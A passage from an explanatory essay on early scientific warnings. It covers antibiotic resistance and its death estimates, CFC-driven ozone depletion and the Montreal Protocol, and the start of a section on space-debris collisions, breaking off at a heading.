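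Fleming was also unlucky in his choice of bacterium, group A streptococci, the usual bacterial cause of a sore throat. Sixty years after his lecture, Courvalin (2005), in *Antimicrobial Drug Resistance*, listed penicillin resistance in these bacteria among the types of resistance that seemed possible but that nobody had yet reported.

### Why resistance looked manageable

Many scientists accepted all this but did not think the problem was urgent. In Landecker's reconstruction, they believed that resistance came from rare mutations and that a mutant could pass it only to its descendants, so each case would stay fairly contained. They also expected that if one drug failed, chemists could alter it or find another. Penicillin had rescued patients whose pneumonia no longer responded to sulfonamides.

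Round numbers show how strong the argument looked. Suppose an infection contains 10⁹ bacteria and one cell in 10⁸ carries a mutation that defeats a given drug. Then

resistant cells = 10⁹ × 10⁻⁸ = 10

Nearly every infection of that size contains some resistant cells before treatment starts. The body's defences can often deal with ten cells, but when they fail, the infection returns in a form the drug cannot cure.

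Now give two drugs at once. If the mutations are independent, the chance that one cell has both is 10⁻⁸ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻¹⁶, and

doubly resistant cells per infection = 10⁹ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 10⁻⁷

Only one infection in ten million would contain such a cell, so a trial with a thousand patients would almost certainly include no such infection. Over 10⁸ treatments, the expected number is 10, an example of the rare event with very many trials described in the first section. Ten cases hardly matter if the strain dies out, but even one can matter if the strain passes from patient to patient.

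The probabilities multiply only when patients take the drugs together. If doctors use the first drug until it fails and then switch, the surviving bacteria grow back to 10⁹ cells, all resistant to the first drug, and about ten of them also resist the second. Each replacement drug is then as likely to fail as the first was. Tuberculosis doctors did combine drugs, adding a synthetic compound to streptomycin after a 1950 trial. For most other infections, doctors usually responded to resistance by switching to the next antibiotic, which made double resistance much more likely than combining the drugs would have.

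There was also evidence that resistance might fade. In 1948 the bacteriologist Amalia Voureka found that resistant bacteria became sensitive to penicillin again after contact with sensitive strains. She still wanted doctors to avoid creating resistance, but she argued that "the process is reversible" and that people should reconsider the prediction that all staphylococci would soon be resistant. She was right that resistance can be lost, but her experiments could not show how fast that would happen in hospitals that used penicillin every day, where resistant strains kept their advantage. Courvalin describes resistance as only "slowly reversible", and cutting the use of a drug does not quickly restore its effectiveness.

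### Four resistances at once

After the Second World War, Japanese doctors treated dysentery caused by *Shigella* bacteria with sulfonamides, and by 1952 only about a fifth of the strains still responded. Doctors turned to streptomycin, chloramphenicol and tetracycline. Strains resistant to several drugs at once soon appeared, some of them in patients who had never taken those drugs.

On the assumptions above, the chance that a single cell has four independent mutations is 10⁻³², or 10⁻²³ for a whole infection. Doctors would have to treat 10²³ infections to expect one case. These odds alone do not rule out mutation, because a strain might collect the four resistances one at a time as it passed through patients on different drugs. But mutation could not explain a 1959 finding by Japanese researchers that the bacteria were passing multiple resistance to other gut bacteria by direct contact,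 without passing on their main chromosome's genes.

The carrier was a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself separately from the chromosome. The American geneticist Joshua Lederberg had studied plasmids earlier in the 1950s, but molecular biologists treated them as a bacterial oddity useful in experiments. Part of what doctors needed to know had therefore already been published, but in a field that had little to do with treating patients.

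A plasmid that carries four resistance genes violates the calculation's assumption that bacteria acquire resistance to each drug independently. Suppose one cell in 10⁸ picks up the plasmid. An infection of 10⁹ bacteria then contains about ten cells that resist all four drugs, the same number that resisted a single drug before, so the other three drugs add no protection. The earlier estimate was 10⁻²³ cells, which is too low by 24 orders of magnitude even if the mutation rates were exactly right. Unlike a constant mutation rate, the fraction of cells that pick up the plasmid also depends on how many carriers are nearby, so it rises as plasmids become more common.

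When resistance genes are linked, using any one of the drugs also favours resistance to the others. American beekeepers treated their hives with tetracyclines for decades, and their bees' gut bacteria now resist both tetracycline and ampicillin, which beekeepers do not use. Researchers do not see the same pattern in Europe, where beekeepers use no antibiotics.

Landecker describes a 1969 epidemic of resistant dysentery in Central America that made hundreds of thousands of people ill and killed thousands. In Mexico, resistance in *Shigella* was most common to the sulfonamides of the 1940s and progressively less common to each drug introduced after them. Plasmids had kept old resistances while gaining new ones. When doctors began using gentamicin in the 1970s, a single plasmid spread resistance to it across continents and between species.

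Resistance genes also existed before people used antibiotics as drugs, so bacteria did not need new mutations to create them. Most antibiotics come from soil microbes, which need protection from their own poisons, and researchers have found resistance genes in permafrost 30,000 years old. *Comparison of Antibiotic Resistance Mechanisms in Antibiotic-Producing and Pathogenic Bacteria* infers the same from reports of resistant bacteria made before penicillin became a drug. The mutation argument was based on how often new resistance genes arise, when it would have been more useful to know how often existing ones reach bacteria that cause disease.

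### Vancomycin and thirty clean years

Chemists isolated vancomycin from a soil bacterium in the 1950s, and for about three decades it seemed to be an exception to antibiotic resistance. Penicillin blocks enzymes that build the bacterial cell wall, but vancomycin attaches to the wall's building blocks, so a single altered enzyme is not enough to escape it. A bacterium has to make a different building block and stop making the usual one, which takes several genes working together. Calculations based on mutation rates suggested this was close to impossible, and many experts thought resistance very unlikely.

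Doctors reported vancomycin resistance in enterococci, a group of gut bacteria, in the late 1980s. The enterococci had acquired a ready-made cluster of resistance genes and later passed the resistance to *S. aureus*. Courvalin compares the cluster with one from a soil bacterium that produces a related antibiotic, and the two closely correspond. He argues that anyone who had studied how antibiotic-producing bacteria protect themselves could have worked out the mechanism long before it appeared in hospitals.

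The long clean record was weaker evidence than it seemed. Parkhill and Johnson (2024), in *Integrating bacterial molecular genetics with chemical biology for renewed antibacterial drug discovery*, looked at the time between the discovery of each class of antibacterial drug and the first detection of resistance to it. The times fit an exponential distribution with a half-life of about 15 years, so

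share of classes still without detected resistance after t years = (1/2)^(t/15)

At 30 years the share is a quarter, so one class in four would last that long even without special protection. Parkhill and Johnson also found that the classes that lasted unusually long tended to be those with a long delay between discovery and use in patients. Bacteria have few chances to become resistant to a drug that isn't being used, so for these classes, years since discovery are a poor measure of how much bacteria have been exposed to the drug.

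### The supply of new drugs

The belief that chemists would always find another drug had good support in the 1950s, when new antibiotics were arriving quickly. It was an extrapolation from the easy part of the search. Parkhill and Johnson compare drug discovery to collecting coupons from packets. If there are k equally common kinds and the collector already has m of them, the average number of packets needed to find a new one is

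k/(k − m)

If a collector buys packets that each contain one of a hundred equally common items, the first packet always holds a new one. A collector with 50 different items needs two more packets on average to find another, one with 90 needs ten, and one with 99 needs a hundred. New antibiotics become harder to find even faster, because some are far more common in soil than others and the common ones were found first. By 1958, companies were rediscovering known substances so often that they built systems to rule them out early. Finding one new class of natural antibiotic now requires screening about ten million species of bacteria.

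Over the decade before the 2024 review, regulators approved 19 new antibacterial drugs. Only two, both for tuberculosis, belonged to new classes. For every antibiotic in clinical use, there are now resistant bacteria somewhere. The slowdown in discovery thus turned a tolerable problem into a serious one without any change in the bacteria. Stewart dates the urgency to the late 1960s, when discovery slowed, although the date is approximate because the harm built up gradually.

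### Emergence and spread

Courvalin separates two steps that the early debate treated as one. Emergence is the first appearance of a resistance in a given kind of bacterium. It depends on chance, and he considers it nearly impossible to predict which mechanism will appear first. Dissemination is the spread that follows, as resistant bacteria multiply, plasmids copy themselves into new hosts, and smaller pieces of DNA move from one plasmid to another. All three processes are exponential, and people can slow them, mainly by using antibiotics less.

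Courvalin goes further and writes that humans cannot affect emergence at all. This seems too strong, because the expected number of new resistances rises with the number of treatments, which people control even when they know nothing about the chance per treatment. His list of resistances still to come also suggests that emergence is partly foreseeable. It included typhoid that resists third-generation cephalosporins, which caused a large outbreak in Pakistan from 2016. The list gave no dates, and some resistances that looked just as likely have not emerged, so it was more useful for deciding what to watch for than for predicting when a resistance would emerge.

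In 1949 researchers discovered by accident that small amounts of antibiotic make livestock grow faster. American regulators licensed medicated feed in 1951, and in 1953 the British Parliament amended its penicillin law to allow it too. One member asked "whether we have all gone mad to want to give penicillin to pigs". Parliament had restricted penicillin in 1947 because small quantities over a long period breed resistance, and the amendment allowed farmers to give it to animals in that way.

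Parliament's decision to allow medicated animal feed was easier to defend if bacteria passed resistance only to their descendants. Resistant bacteria in a pig would then threaten people only if those same bacteria could infect people. Once scientists knew that bacteria also pass genes to each other on plasmids, they could see that harmless pig bacteria were a danger too, since their resistance genes could spread to human gut bacteria and from there to a pathogen. In 1969, sixteen years after Parliament allowed the practice, the Swann report, commissioned by the British government, concluded that medicated feed was contributing to resistance and called for a partial ban. Stewart, who compares early warnings partly by how much feedback people get along the way, judges that the response was slow but fast enough to avoid the worst outcome.

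Using fewer antibiotics does help, though perhaps less than the argument so far suggests. Singer and colleagues (2026) compared antibiotic use and resistance across 114 countries in *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption*, using data on more than 30 million bacterial samples. They estimate that 10 per cent lower use would be associated with about 38,000 fewer deaths from resistance a year, around 3 per cent of the total. The estimate is limited because countries differ in many other ways and poorer ones supplied little of the data. But a small effect fits the biology reasonably well, because plasmids already in circulation do not disappear when prescriptions fall a little.

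### Counting the deaths

The best-known forecast comes from a review that the British government commissioned from the economist Jim O'Neill. In 2014 it warned that resistance could kill 10 million people a year by 2050. In *Will 10 Million People Die a Year due to Antimicrobial Resistance*, de Kraker, Stewardson and Harbarth (2016) accept that the burden is large and likely to grow, but find problems at every step of the calculation.

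The estimate began with the number of bloodstream infections in a European monitoring network. The analysts applied the network's rates to whole countries, although large specialist hospitals are over-represented in it. For countries outside Europe, they multiplied the average European rate by population. They then multiplied the number of infections by the measured share that are resistant, which is often too high where doctors test few patients. Suppose 20 of 100 infections are resistant, and doctors test only 40 patients, including all 20 with resistant infections because their treatment is failing. The measured share would be 50 per cent, although the true share is 20 per cent.

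To include infections elsewhere in the body, the analysts used ratios from two hospital studies, one with 12 relevant bloodstream cases and the other with four. The scenario that seems to lie behind the 10 million then assumed that resistance rises by 40 percentage points and that infections double. For a bacterium with 20 per cent resistance today, these assumptions together multiply deaths by six, and de Kraker and colleagues found no data to support either. The scenario also held constant the risk of dying from each infection, which has been falling. The review called its numbers "broad brush estimates", but most people who repeat the 10 million omit that caveat.

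A much larger study, *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024), has since produced estimates with uncertainty ranges. It counts deaths in two ways. Attributable deaths are those that would have been avoided if the same infections had been treatable with the usual drugs. Associated deaths are those that would have been avoided if the patients had had no resistant infection.

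| Year | Attributable deaths | Associated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.06 million | 4.78 million |
| 2019 | 1.20 million | 4.94 million |
| 2021 | 1.14 million | 4.71 million |
| 2050 (forecast) | 1.91 million | 8.22 million |

Naghavi and colleagues compare the 10 million with their own figure of about 8 million associated deaths and describe the 10 million as somewhat larger. The 2014 review tried to estimate deaths that resistance itself causes, so their figure of 1.91 million attributable deaths seems the better comparison, and it is about a fifth of the 10 million. Neither comparison is exact, because the 2014 review covered fewer kinds of resistant bacteria and also included HIV and malaria.

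Annual deaths associated with antibiotic resistance rose by only 163,000 between 1990 and 2019 because much larger changes nearly cancelled out. Population growth and ageing added about 2.5 million deaths a year, and a rising share of resistant bacteria added another 675,000. Better prevention and treatment of sepsis, the body's dangerous reaction to severe infection, reduced the total by about 3.1 million. Someone who followed only the total might have concluded that resistance was barely getting worse.

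The forecast totals 39.1 million attributable deaths from 2025 to 2050. Most of the increase comes from a larger and older population, while the age-adjusted death rate falls. The model extends present trends and leaves out any new resistant pathogen, so it cannot predict another surprise like vancomycin resistance. Sparse data from before 2000 also make the starting point uncertain.

Current estimates of deaths from resistance may be too low. Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, reports in *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* that in a study of 10,000 patients in 19 Asian countries, resistance was behind many more of the deaths from severe hospital infections than models had suggested. In November 2026 the World Health Organization (WHO) was still citing the death estimates for 2021. Shetty (2026), in *Without Urgent Action, AMR Could Cause 39 Million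 Deaths By 2050*, reports from the WHO's latest survey that only 42 countries have funded their plans against resistance, and that more than one in four countries cannot test for resistance in the bacteria the WHO monitors, even in their best-equipped laboratories.

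## CFCs and the ozone layer: a hazard deduced before anyone could measure it

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They don't burn, aren't poisonous and react with almost nothing, so from the 1930s manufacturers put them in refrigerators, and later in air conditioners, foams and spray cans. Yearly output of the two main ones, CFC-11 and CFC-12, rose from about 20,000 tonnes in 1945 to over 800,000 in 1974 (Schummer, 2020, *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*). In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that these gases would destroy part of the ozone layer, which lies mostly between 15 and 50 kilometres up and absorbs the most damaging ultraviolet light from the sun. Nobody could measure such a loss then, and scientists did not establish one over the populated parts of the world until 1988,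 ten years after the United States had banned most CFC sprays.

### Lovelock's measurements

The British scientist James Lovelock had invented a detector that could find CFCs at a few parts per trillion, and around 1970 he found CFC-11 in the air of western Ireland. The level rose up to twentyfold when the wind blew from continental Europe, which led Lovelock to suggest using the gas to trace air movements (Christie 2001, *Molina and Rowland*). He then proposed measuring it all the way to Antarctica. A funding panel turned him down because it thought nobody could detect so little, but he sailed anyway in 1971 and found CFC-11 in every sample, at roughly 40 to 70 parts per trillion.

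Over the whole atmosphere, 70 parts per trillion came to about as much of the gas as industry had ever made, so almost none had disappeared. Lovelock's estimate of the total nearly matched one from Ray McCarthy, who ran the CFC laboratory at DuPont, the largest producer. In his 1973 paper, which Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved* quotes, Lovelock wrote that the presence of the compounds "constitutes no conceivable hazard". This was fair for an inert gas at that concentration, but it didn't account for what he had just shown, that the concentration would keep rising for as long as people released the gas.

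Rowland heard about the matching estimates at a scientific meeting. He wondered where the molecules would end up, because he thought ultraviolet light ought to break them apart somewhere. Molina, who joined his group in 1973, chose the problem from several on offer. Neither had worked on the atmosphere before, and they did not start with a suspicion about ozone. They had a paper ready in about four months, based almost entirely on published data, with some added measurements of how CFCs absorb ultraviolet light.

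### Where the molecules end up

*Stratospheric ozone depletion* (Rowland, 2006) describes how the lower atmosphere normally removes a gas. Sunlight breaks up coloured gases such as chlorine within about an hour. Rain washes out soluble ones such as hydrogen chloride within a few months. Hydroxyl (OH), a reactive fragment of the water molecule, reacts with almost anything in which hydrogen is bound to carbon. CFCs are transparent, barely dissolve and contain no hydrogen, so none of these processes removes them.

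Ultraviolet light with a wavelength below about 230 nanometres can destroy CFCs, but oxygen and ozone absorb all of it before it reaches the lower atmosphere. A CFC molecule therefore survives until it drifts up to around 30 kilometres, above 98 per cent of the air, where the light breaks off a chlorine atom. Very few molecules are that high at any moment, so the average one lasts for decades. Molina and Rowland calculated lifetimes of 40 to 150 years.

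The chlorine atom then reacts with ozone (O₃):

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first step destroys an ozone molecule. The second uses up an oxygen atom that could have formed another one, and it frees the chlorine atom to start again. Chlorine is a catalyst, because it speeds up the reaction without being used up. The Lawrence Hall of Science reports that Molina and Rowland had expected negligible ozone loss, because so little CFC reaches the stratosphere, until they worked out the second step.

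A chlorine atom at that height is about a thousand times more likely to react with ozone than with methane, which would turn it into inactive hydrogen chloride. If each round has a 999 in 1,000 chance of leading to another, the chain formula of the first section gives

average chain = 1/(1 − 0.999) = 1,000

Hydrogen chloride holds chlorine only temporarily, because hydroxyl frees it again. Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, estimates that each chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere, equivalent to about a hundred chains of roughly 1,000 molecules each. The number of chlorine atoms doesn't increase, so this isn't runaway growth.

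The 1974 paper also compared the chlorine with natural nitric oxide, which destroys ozone in a similar cycle. Natural processes supply the stratosphere with 25 to 150 million nitric oxide molecules per second above each square centimetre of ground. CFC production at the 1972 rate would eventually release about 50 million chlorine atoms per second over the same area, and the slow step of the chlorine cycle runs about six times as fast as that of the nitric oxide cycle. CFC production of less than a million tonnes a year was therefore on course to rival one of the main natural controls on ozone.

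### A stock far below its ceiling

The stock equation of the first section shows how far the build-up still had to go. With constant emissions E and lifetime τ, the stock approaches E × τ. At 0.8 million tonnes a year,

0.8 × 50 = 40 million tonnes
0.8 × 100 = 80 million tonnes

for lifetimes of 50 and 100 years. Molina and Rowland reckoned that the atmosphere held about five years' worth of production, or 4 million tonnes. As a check, steady growth between Schummer's figures for 1945 and 1974 would be about 13.5 per cent a year and would give a total output of about 6 million tonnes, half of it from the last five and a half years. Some of that was still inside refrigerators and foams. The stock would therefore grow ten- to twentyfold even if output never rose again. Molina and Rowland, with their wider range of lifetimes, gave 10 to 30 times.

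The exact lifetime of CFCs made little difference at first. If industry had held output at its 1974 level, the stock would have reached about 18 million tonnes by 1999 with a 50-year lifetime and 21 million with a 100-year one, more than quadrupling in either case.

The gas also takes years to rise. Molina and Rowland pointed out that any ozone loss, once observed, would keep getting worse for some time after emissions were cut, and that recovery could take about as long as the gases last. They concluded that the atmosphere probably could not absorb even the existing rate of release without important consequences, and Rowland soon called for a worldwide ban.

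### Objections from industry

Critics, many of them from the companies that made or used CFCs, attacked each step of the argument. Some objected that the gases were too heavy to reach the stratosphere, since a molecule of CFC-11 weighs 4.7 times as much as an average molecule of air. But turbulence carries heavy and light gases upwards together, to heights of 100 kilometres or more. In 1975 two research groups sent up balloons with empty containers that opened at set heights. The samples matched the calculated profile, in which CFC-11 thins out rapidly above about 15 kilometres and has almost vanished by 35. This showed that the gas was reaching the stratosphere and being destroyed at the heights where Molina and Rowland had said ultraviolet light would destroy it.

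A better objection was that some overlooked process, perhaps in soil or the sea, might remove CFCs lower down. Chemists could test for all such processes at once because every CFC molecule comes from a factory. They could compare the amount released with the amount still in the air, and any gap would reveal a loss even if nobody knew its cause. In the Northern Hemisphere, the concentration of CFC-11 rose from about 70 parts per trillion in 1971 to 170 in 1979 and 250 in 1987. By 1995 the comparison gave lifetimes of 50 years for CFC-11 and 102 for CFC-12, well within the ranges that Molina and Rowland had calculated by assuming that no such process existed.

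Industry also pointed to volcanoes as a much larger natural source of chlorine. However, most eruptions don't reach the stratosphere, and water droplets in the cooling plume dissolve most of the hydrogen chloride. The last objection was that nobody had observed any loss of ozone. This was true, but the theory predicted that the loss would still be too small to see, so the lack of observed loss was hardly evidence either way. DuPont said repeatedly from 1974 that it would stop production if credible evidence showed harm. Schummer regards the argument over what counted as credible partly as a delaying tactic.

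### Estimates of the eventual loss

In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences largely supported the theory. It expected emissions at the 1973 rate to eventually reduce ozone by about 7 per cent, with a range of 2 to 20, according to *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout* in the magazine Resources. The loss would start at about 0.1 per cent a year. By the trend formula in the first section, a loss that slow would take about 30 years to detect, even with monthly noise of only 5 per cent.

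A loss of a few per cent matters because ultraviolet light at the ground increases by about 2 per cent for each 1 per cent of ozone lost, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). The newspaper cited a 1982 Academy estimate that each 1 per cent lost would cause an extra 12,000 to 30,000 cases of skin cancer.

Later assessments moved a long way in both directions. The table gives the eventual loss if emissions stayed roughly constant.

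| Assessment | Eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| US National Academy, 1976 | about 7% |
| US National Academy, 1979 | 16.5% |
| World Meteorological Organization, 1981 | 5 to 9% |
| US National Academy, 1984 | 2 to 4% |
| World Meteorological Organization, 1985 | 5 to 9% |

When the estimate of ozone depletion more than doubled in 1979, a British government report called such figures of doubtful significance (Jacobs, 1980, *New assessments of ozone depletion*). The European Commission (1980) quoted a NASA estimate of 15 to 18 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of 7.5 to 29.8 per cent. By 1984 the Academy's best figures were below that range.

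Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, a chapter of the 1985 assessment, explain why the predicted ozone loss kept changing. A group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had rerun the same calculation almost every year with the latest chemistry, always assuming emissions at the 1974 rate. Its estimate of the eventual loss was 14 per cent in 1975, 7 in 1977, 19 in 1979, 5 in 1981, 4 in 1984 and 7 in 1985. Most of the change came from new laboratory measurements of the reactions that control hydroxyl. Hydroxyl frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride and also binds nitrogen dioxide, which would otherwise bind ClO, so more hydroxyl means more ozone loss. Nobody had measured how much hydroxyl there was at the relevant altitudes.

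Chlorine's effect on ozone, like the warming of the previous century, was easier to find in one layer than in the total. A reader in 1984 could reasonably have thought the problem was fading, and some calculations were even more reassuring. When modellers raised chlorine to 8 parts per billion and doubled methane and carbon dioxide, the change in total ozone ranged from a gain of 0.2 per cent to a loss of 5.2 per cent. But in the same runs, every model showed a loss of 35 to 55 per cent at 40 kilometres, and gains lower down offset much of that loss in the total. The Academy had concluded in 1982 that ozone at about that height was already declining.

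The 1985 assessment also tested how far the known uncertainties could change the forecast. Richard Stolarski and Anne Douglass ran a model 329 times, drawing every reaction rate at random from its range of measurement error. At 1985 emissions, the average eventual ozone loss was 6.2 per cent with a standard deviation of 5.5, so a range of one standard deviation around the average barely excluded zero loss. At 3.5 times those emissions, the average was 31 per cent with a standard deviation of 17. Relative to the predicted loss, the uncertainty was therefore larger at 1985 emissions, the level people were arguing about.

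### The hole over Antarctica

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay was dropping sharply every spring. The October average had fallen from 300–320 Dobson units in the 1960s to under 200 by 1984. A hundred Dobson units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure. The fall was about eight times the normal year-to-year variation in the October average, which had been only about 13 units in the station's first decade. Satellite maps soon showed that the loss extended over the whole south polar region.

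Several models had predicted larger ozone losses near the poles than in the tropics, but none came close to predicting the loss of a third of the ozone within weeks. The main loss was also at roughly 14 to 22 kilometres, rather than the 40 kilometres the models had predicted.

The models lacked clouds. In the dark Antarctic winter a ring of strong winds isolates the air over the pole, which cools to around −80 °C, and thin clouds of ice and nitric acid form in the stratosphere. Most of the chlorine there is normally stored in two inactive compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. On the surface of cloud particles they react:

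HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The chlorine gas escapes into the air, and the first weak sunlight of spring splits it into atoms. The nitric acid stays in the cloud, so little nitrogen dioxide is left to bind the chlorine again.

At these heights there are too few free oxygen atoms for the second step of the usual cycle. Instead, two ClO molecules join, and sunlight splits the pair into two chlorine atoms and an oxygen molecule. The rate of this step rises with the square of the amount of ClO, as with the encounters between pairs in the first section. This helps explain why October ozone barely changed for two decades while CFCs rose, and then fell steeply.

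Molina and Rowland had knowingly left these reactions out of their 1974 paper. They considered only reactions between gases and wrote that chemists knew essentially nothing about how chlorine might react on particles. In 1984 Rowland's colleague Sato found that chlorine nitrate reacted very quickly on the walls of laboratory vessels, but nobody had put such reactions into the models that produced the official estimates. Johnston and colleagues distinguish errors in measured reaction rates, which can be explored by running a model many times with randomly varied rates, from reactions that a model omits because data are lacking or because "no one has thought of them yet". NASA's 95 per cent range covered only the errors in measured rates. Scientists had ruled out unknown sinks for CFCs by comparing the amount produced with the amount in the air, but no similar test could rule out unknown ways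 of destroying ozone.

Some scientists thought that winds or the solar cycle had caused the hole. In 1987 a NASA aircraft flew into the polar air at 18 kilometres to test these explanations. On 23 August it measured very high chlorine monoxide (ClO) but almost normal ozone, since the sun had been back for only a few days. By 16 September about two-thirds of the ozone at that height had gone, and ozone was low wherever ClO was high. That sequence is hard to explain unless chlorine was destroying the ozone.

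### What happened to the satellite data

A NASA satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978. According to RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, which cites statements by members of the NASA team, the satellite's software flagged any value under 180 Dobson units as suspect but kept it. Nobody had ever observed a value below 200, and the instrument's calibration did not extend that low. This account differs from a popular story that the software threw the low values away. Schummer repeats a version of that story in which NASA mistook the values for errors for several years.

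When the team began processing the October 1983 data in August 1984, it noticed a surge of flags over Antarctica. It compared the satellite readings with those from the American ground station at the South Pole, which had reported about 300 units for that month. The station's figure was wrong because its operators had read the wrong channels on their instrument, but at first the mismatch suggested a fault in the satellite. By December 1984 the NASA team trusted its data enough to submit a summary for a conference the following August, but Farman's group published first.

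Farman was less forgiving, recalling in an interview that the software had flagged about 70 per cent of one October's data and that nobody was looking. Both accounts may be true of different months. A Japanese station also recorded very low ozone in 1982, but when Shigeru Chubachi presented the readings in 1984, colleagues told him to check his calibration. Shanklin wrote to NASA to ask whether its satellite confirmed the Halley values and got no reply. For perhaps a year, the delay came from poor communication between groups that had already detected the loss.

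### From spray cans to a treaty

Governments first restricted CFCs when ozone loss had been calculated but not yet measured. American shoppers had already begun to avoid CFC sprays when the United States banned CFCs in all but essential sprays in 1978. Canada, Sweden, Denmark and Norway adopted similar rules. The United States accounted for almost half of world use, so global output fell for a few years. Then car air conditioning and circuit-board cleaning replaced the lost use, and output grew again by several per cent a year, according to a National Academies account.

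In March 1985, two months before Farman's paper, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which created a framework for research and later rules but set no limits on CFCs. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required a 50 per cent cut in CFC production by the end of the century. Its negotiators knew about the hole, but the decisive flights took place the same month, too late to influence the text.

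The stock equation shows that a 50 per cent cut was not enough. By 1987 CFC-11 had risen to about 3.6 times its 1971 level, so if CFC-12 had kept pace, the stock was around 14 million tonnes. Emissions were about a million tonnes a year, and halving them would have let the stock grow towards a ceiling of 25 to 50 million tonnes. In 1988 an international panel found that ozone had also declined over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan, and producers came to support a complete phase-out. Governments agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries to the start of 1996.

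The runs by Stolarski and Douglass give a rough idea of a world without the protocol. If emissions had grown by 3 per cent a year from 1985, they would have reached 3.5 times their starting level around 2027. At that level, the model's eventual ozone loss averaged 31 per cent, and was 40 per cent with the recommended reaction rates, although the full loss would have taken many more decades. The model had no polar clouds, so it probably understated the damage.

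After the restrictions, the shorter-lived gases stopped rising first. Methyl chloroform, a solvent that lasts about five years, peaked in 1992 and began to fall. By 1995 CFC-11 had levelled off, while the longer-lived CFC-12 was still rising at up to half its earlier rate. Ozone was still declining. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 had supplied particles on which chlorine could react far from the poles, and global ozone reached record lows over the next two years. Other particles in the stratosphere, including metal from burning satellites, could contribute to ozone loss in the same way.

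In his 2006 review, Rowland described ozone holes about as severe as those of the late 1980s and expected recovery to take the rest of the century. Schummer gives a similar date for recovery and reports that researchers traced new CFC-11 emissions after 2012 to eastern Asia, in apparent breach of the protocol. Even if all emissions had stopped at the start of 1996, about half of the CFC-11 and three-quarters of the CFC-12 then in the air would still be there in 2026, based on the lifetimes of 45 and 100 years in Rowland's review. The real shares must be higher, because poorer countries had later deadlines and old equipment kept leaking.

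### Whether someone should have looked sooner

Companies had sold CFCs for about forty years before Rowland asked what became of them. Schummer argues that scientists have a moral duty to look for hazards like this one and warn people about them. He derives this from the duty to rescue. A passer-by who can swim ought to help someone who is drowning if the risk is small, and scientists are sometimes the only people who can foresee a danger. He accepts that the duty has limits, since nobody can test every chemical under every condition, and he suggests starting where people suspect the greatest harm.

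That advice would not have led anyone to CFCs, which people chose because they seemed so safe. Schummer himself notes that no chemist at the time thought of the ability to destroy ozone as a property of a compound. Rowland's question worked because it required no suspicion of harm. For any substance that industry makes in quantity, a chemist can ask how much people have released, how much is left, what eventually destroys it and what the breakdown products do. Lovelock and McCarthy had already answered the first two questions for CFCs, and two newcomers to the field answered the others in about four months.

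## Space debris: collisions that grow with the square of the number of objects

Dead satellites, spent rocket stages and fragments of both have outnumbered working satellites since the start of the space age. They move so fast that a fragment weighing less than a kilogram can destroy a satellite of nearly a tonne. In 1978 two NASA scientists, Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais, asked what happens to objects left in orbit, much as Rowland had asked what happens to CFCs after their release. They argued that the objects would begin to break one another up by about 2000, and that the fragments would cause further collisions.

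### An idea from the asteroid belt

Kessler began by studying asteroids. His *List of Publications* includes a 1968 estimate of how much debris there is among them and a 1971 paper on the danger to spacecraft crossing the asteroid belt. His first note on debris around the Earth came in 1976. In an interview with Aerospace America, he recalled that others had counted the objects that might damage a satellite, but nobody had worked out how debris from collisions would accumulate.

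Astronomers already had a theory of how belts of debris develop around a larger body. Two objects that orbit the same body and pass through the same distance from it will, with rare exceptions, eventually collide. Their fragments stay at about that distance, which leaves more objects to collide, so collisions become more frequent. In *Collision frequency of artificial satellites* (1978), Kessler and Cour-Palais applied this reasoning to satellites. They concluded that a belt of debris could begin to form around the Earth before 2000 and become a significant problem in the following century.

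### Why collisions overtake explosions

Objects in orbit cross one another's paths at all angles, so a simple model treats them like the molecules of a gas:

collisions per second = ½ × n² × σ × v × V

Here n is the number of objects per cubic kilometre, σ is the collision area (the target area two objects present to each other), v is their average relative speed, and V is the volume they share. The factor of ½ avoids counting each pair twice. Doubling the number of objects in the same volume quadruples the collision rate, as with the encounters between pairs in the first section.

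When the number of objects in orbit doubles, explosions only double, because each rocket stage or satellite has some chance of blowing up whatever the others do. Collisions quadruple, so if the number of objects keeps growing, they must eventually produce more debris than explosions, even if explosions produce far more at first.

The US military catalogue listed 3,866 objects in 1976. If they were spread evenly between 200 and 2,000 kilometres up, with a relative speed of 10 kilometres a second and the collision area of 4 square metres that Kessler and Cour-Palais used, there would be about 0.007 collisions a year. Kessler and Cour-Palais worked from the actual orbits of 125 randomly chosen objects and got 0.013, or one collision every 77 years. Real orbits crowd together at certain altitudes, which makes collisions more likely.

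For any other number of objects N in similar orbits,

collisions per year = 0.013 × (N/3,866)²

By 2009 the catalogue held about 13,000 objects, 3.4 times as many, which raises the rate about elevenfold to 0.15 a year. *The Kessler Syndrome* (Kessler, 2009) gives 0.13 a year, or one catastrophic collision every eight years. A catastrophic collision is one that breaks the target apart completely.

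The formula also gives a rough date for the first collision. That date depends much more on whether the catalogue keeps growing than on how fast it grows. If the catalogue grows by 320 objects a year from 1976, the expected number of collisions reaches one in about 1997. At 510 objects a year it reaches one in about 1992, and with no growth it does so in 2053.

### How the forecast turned out

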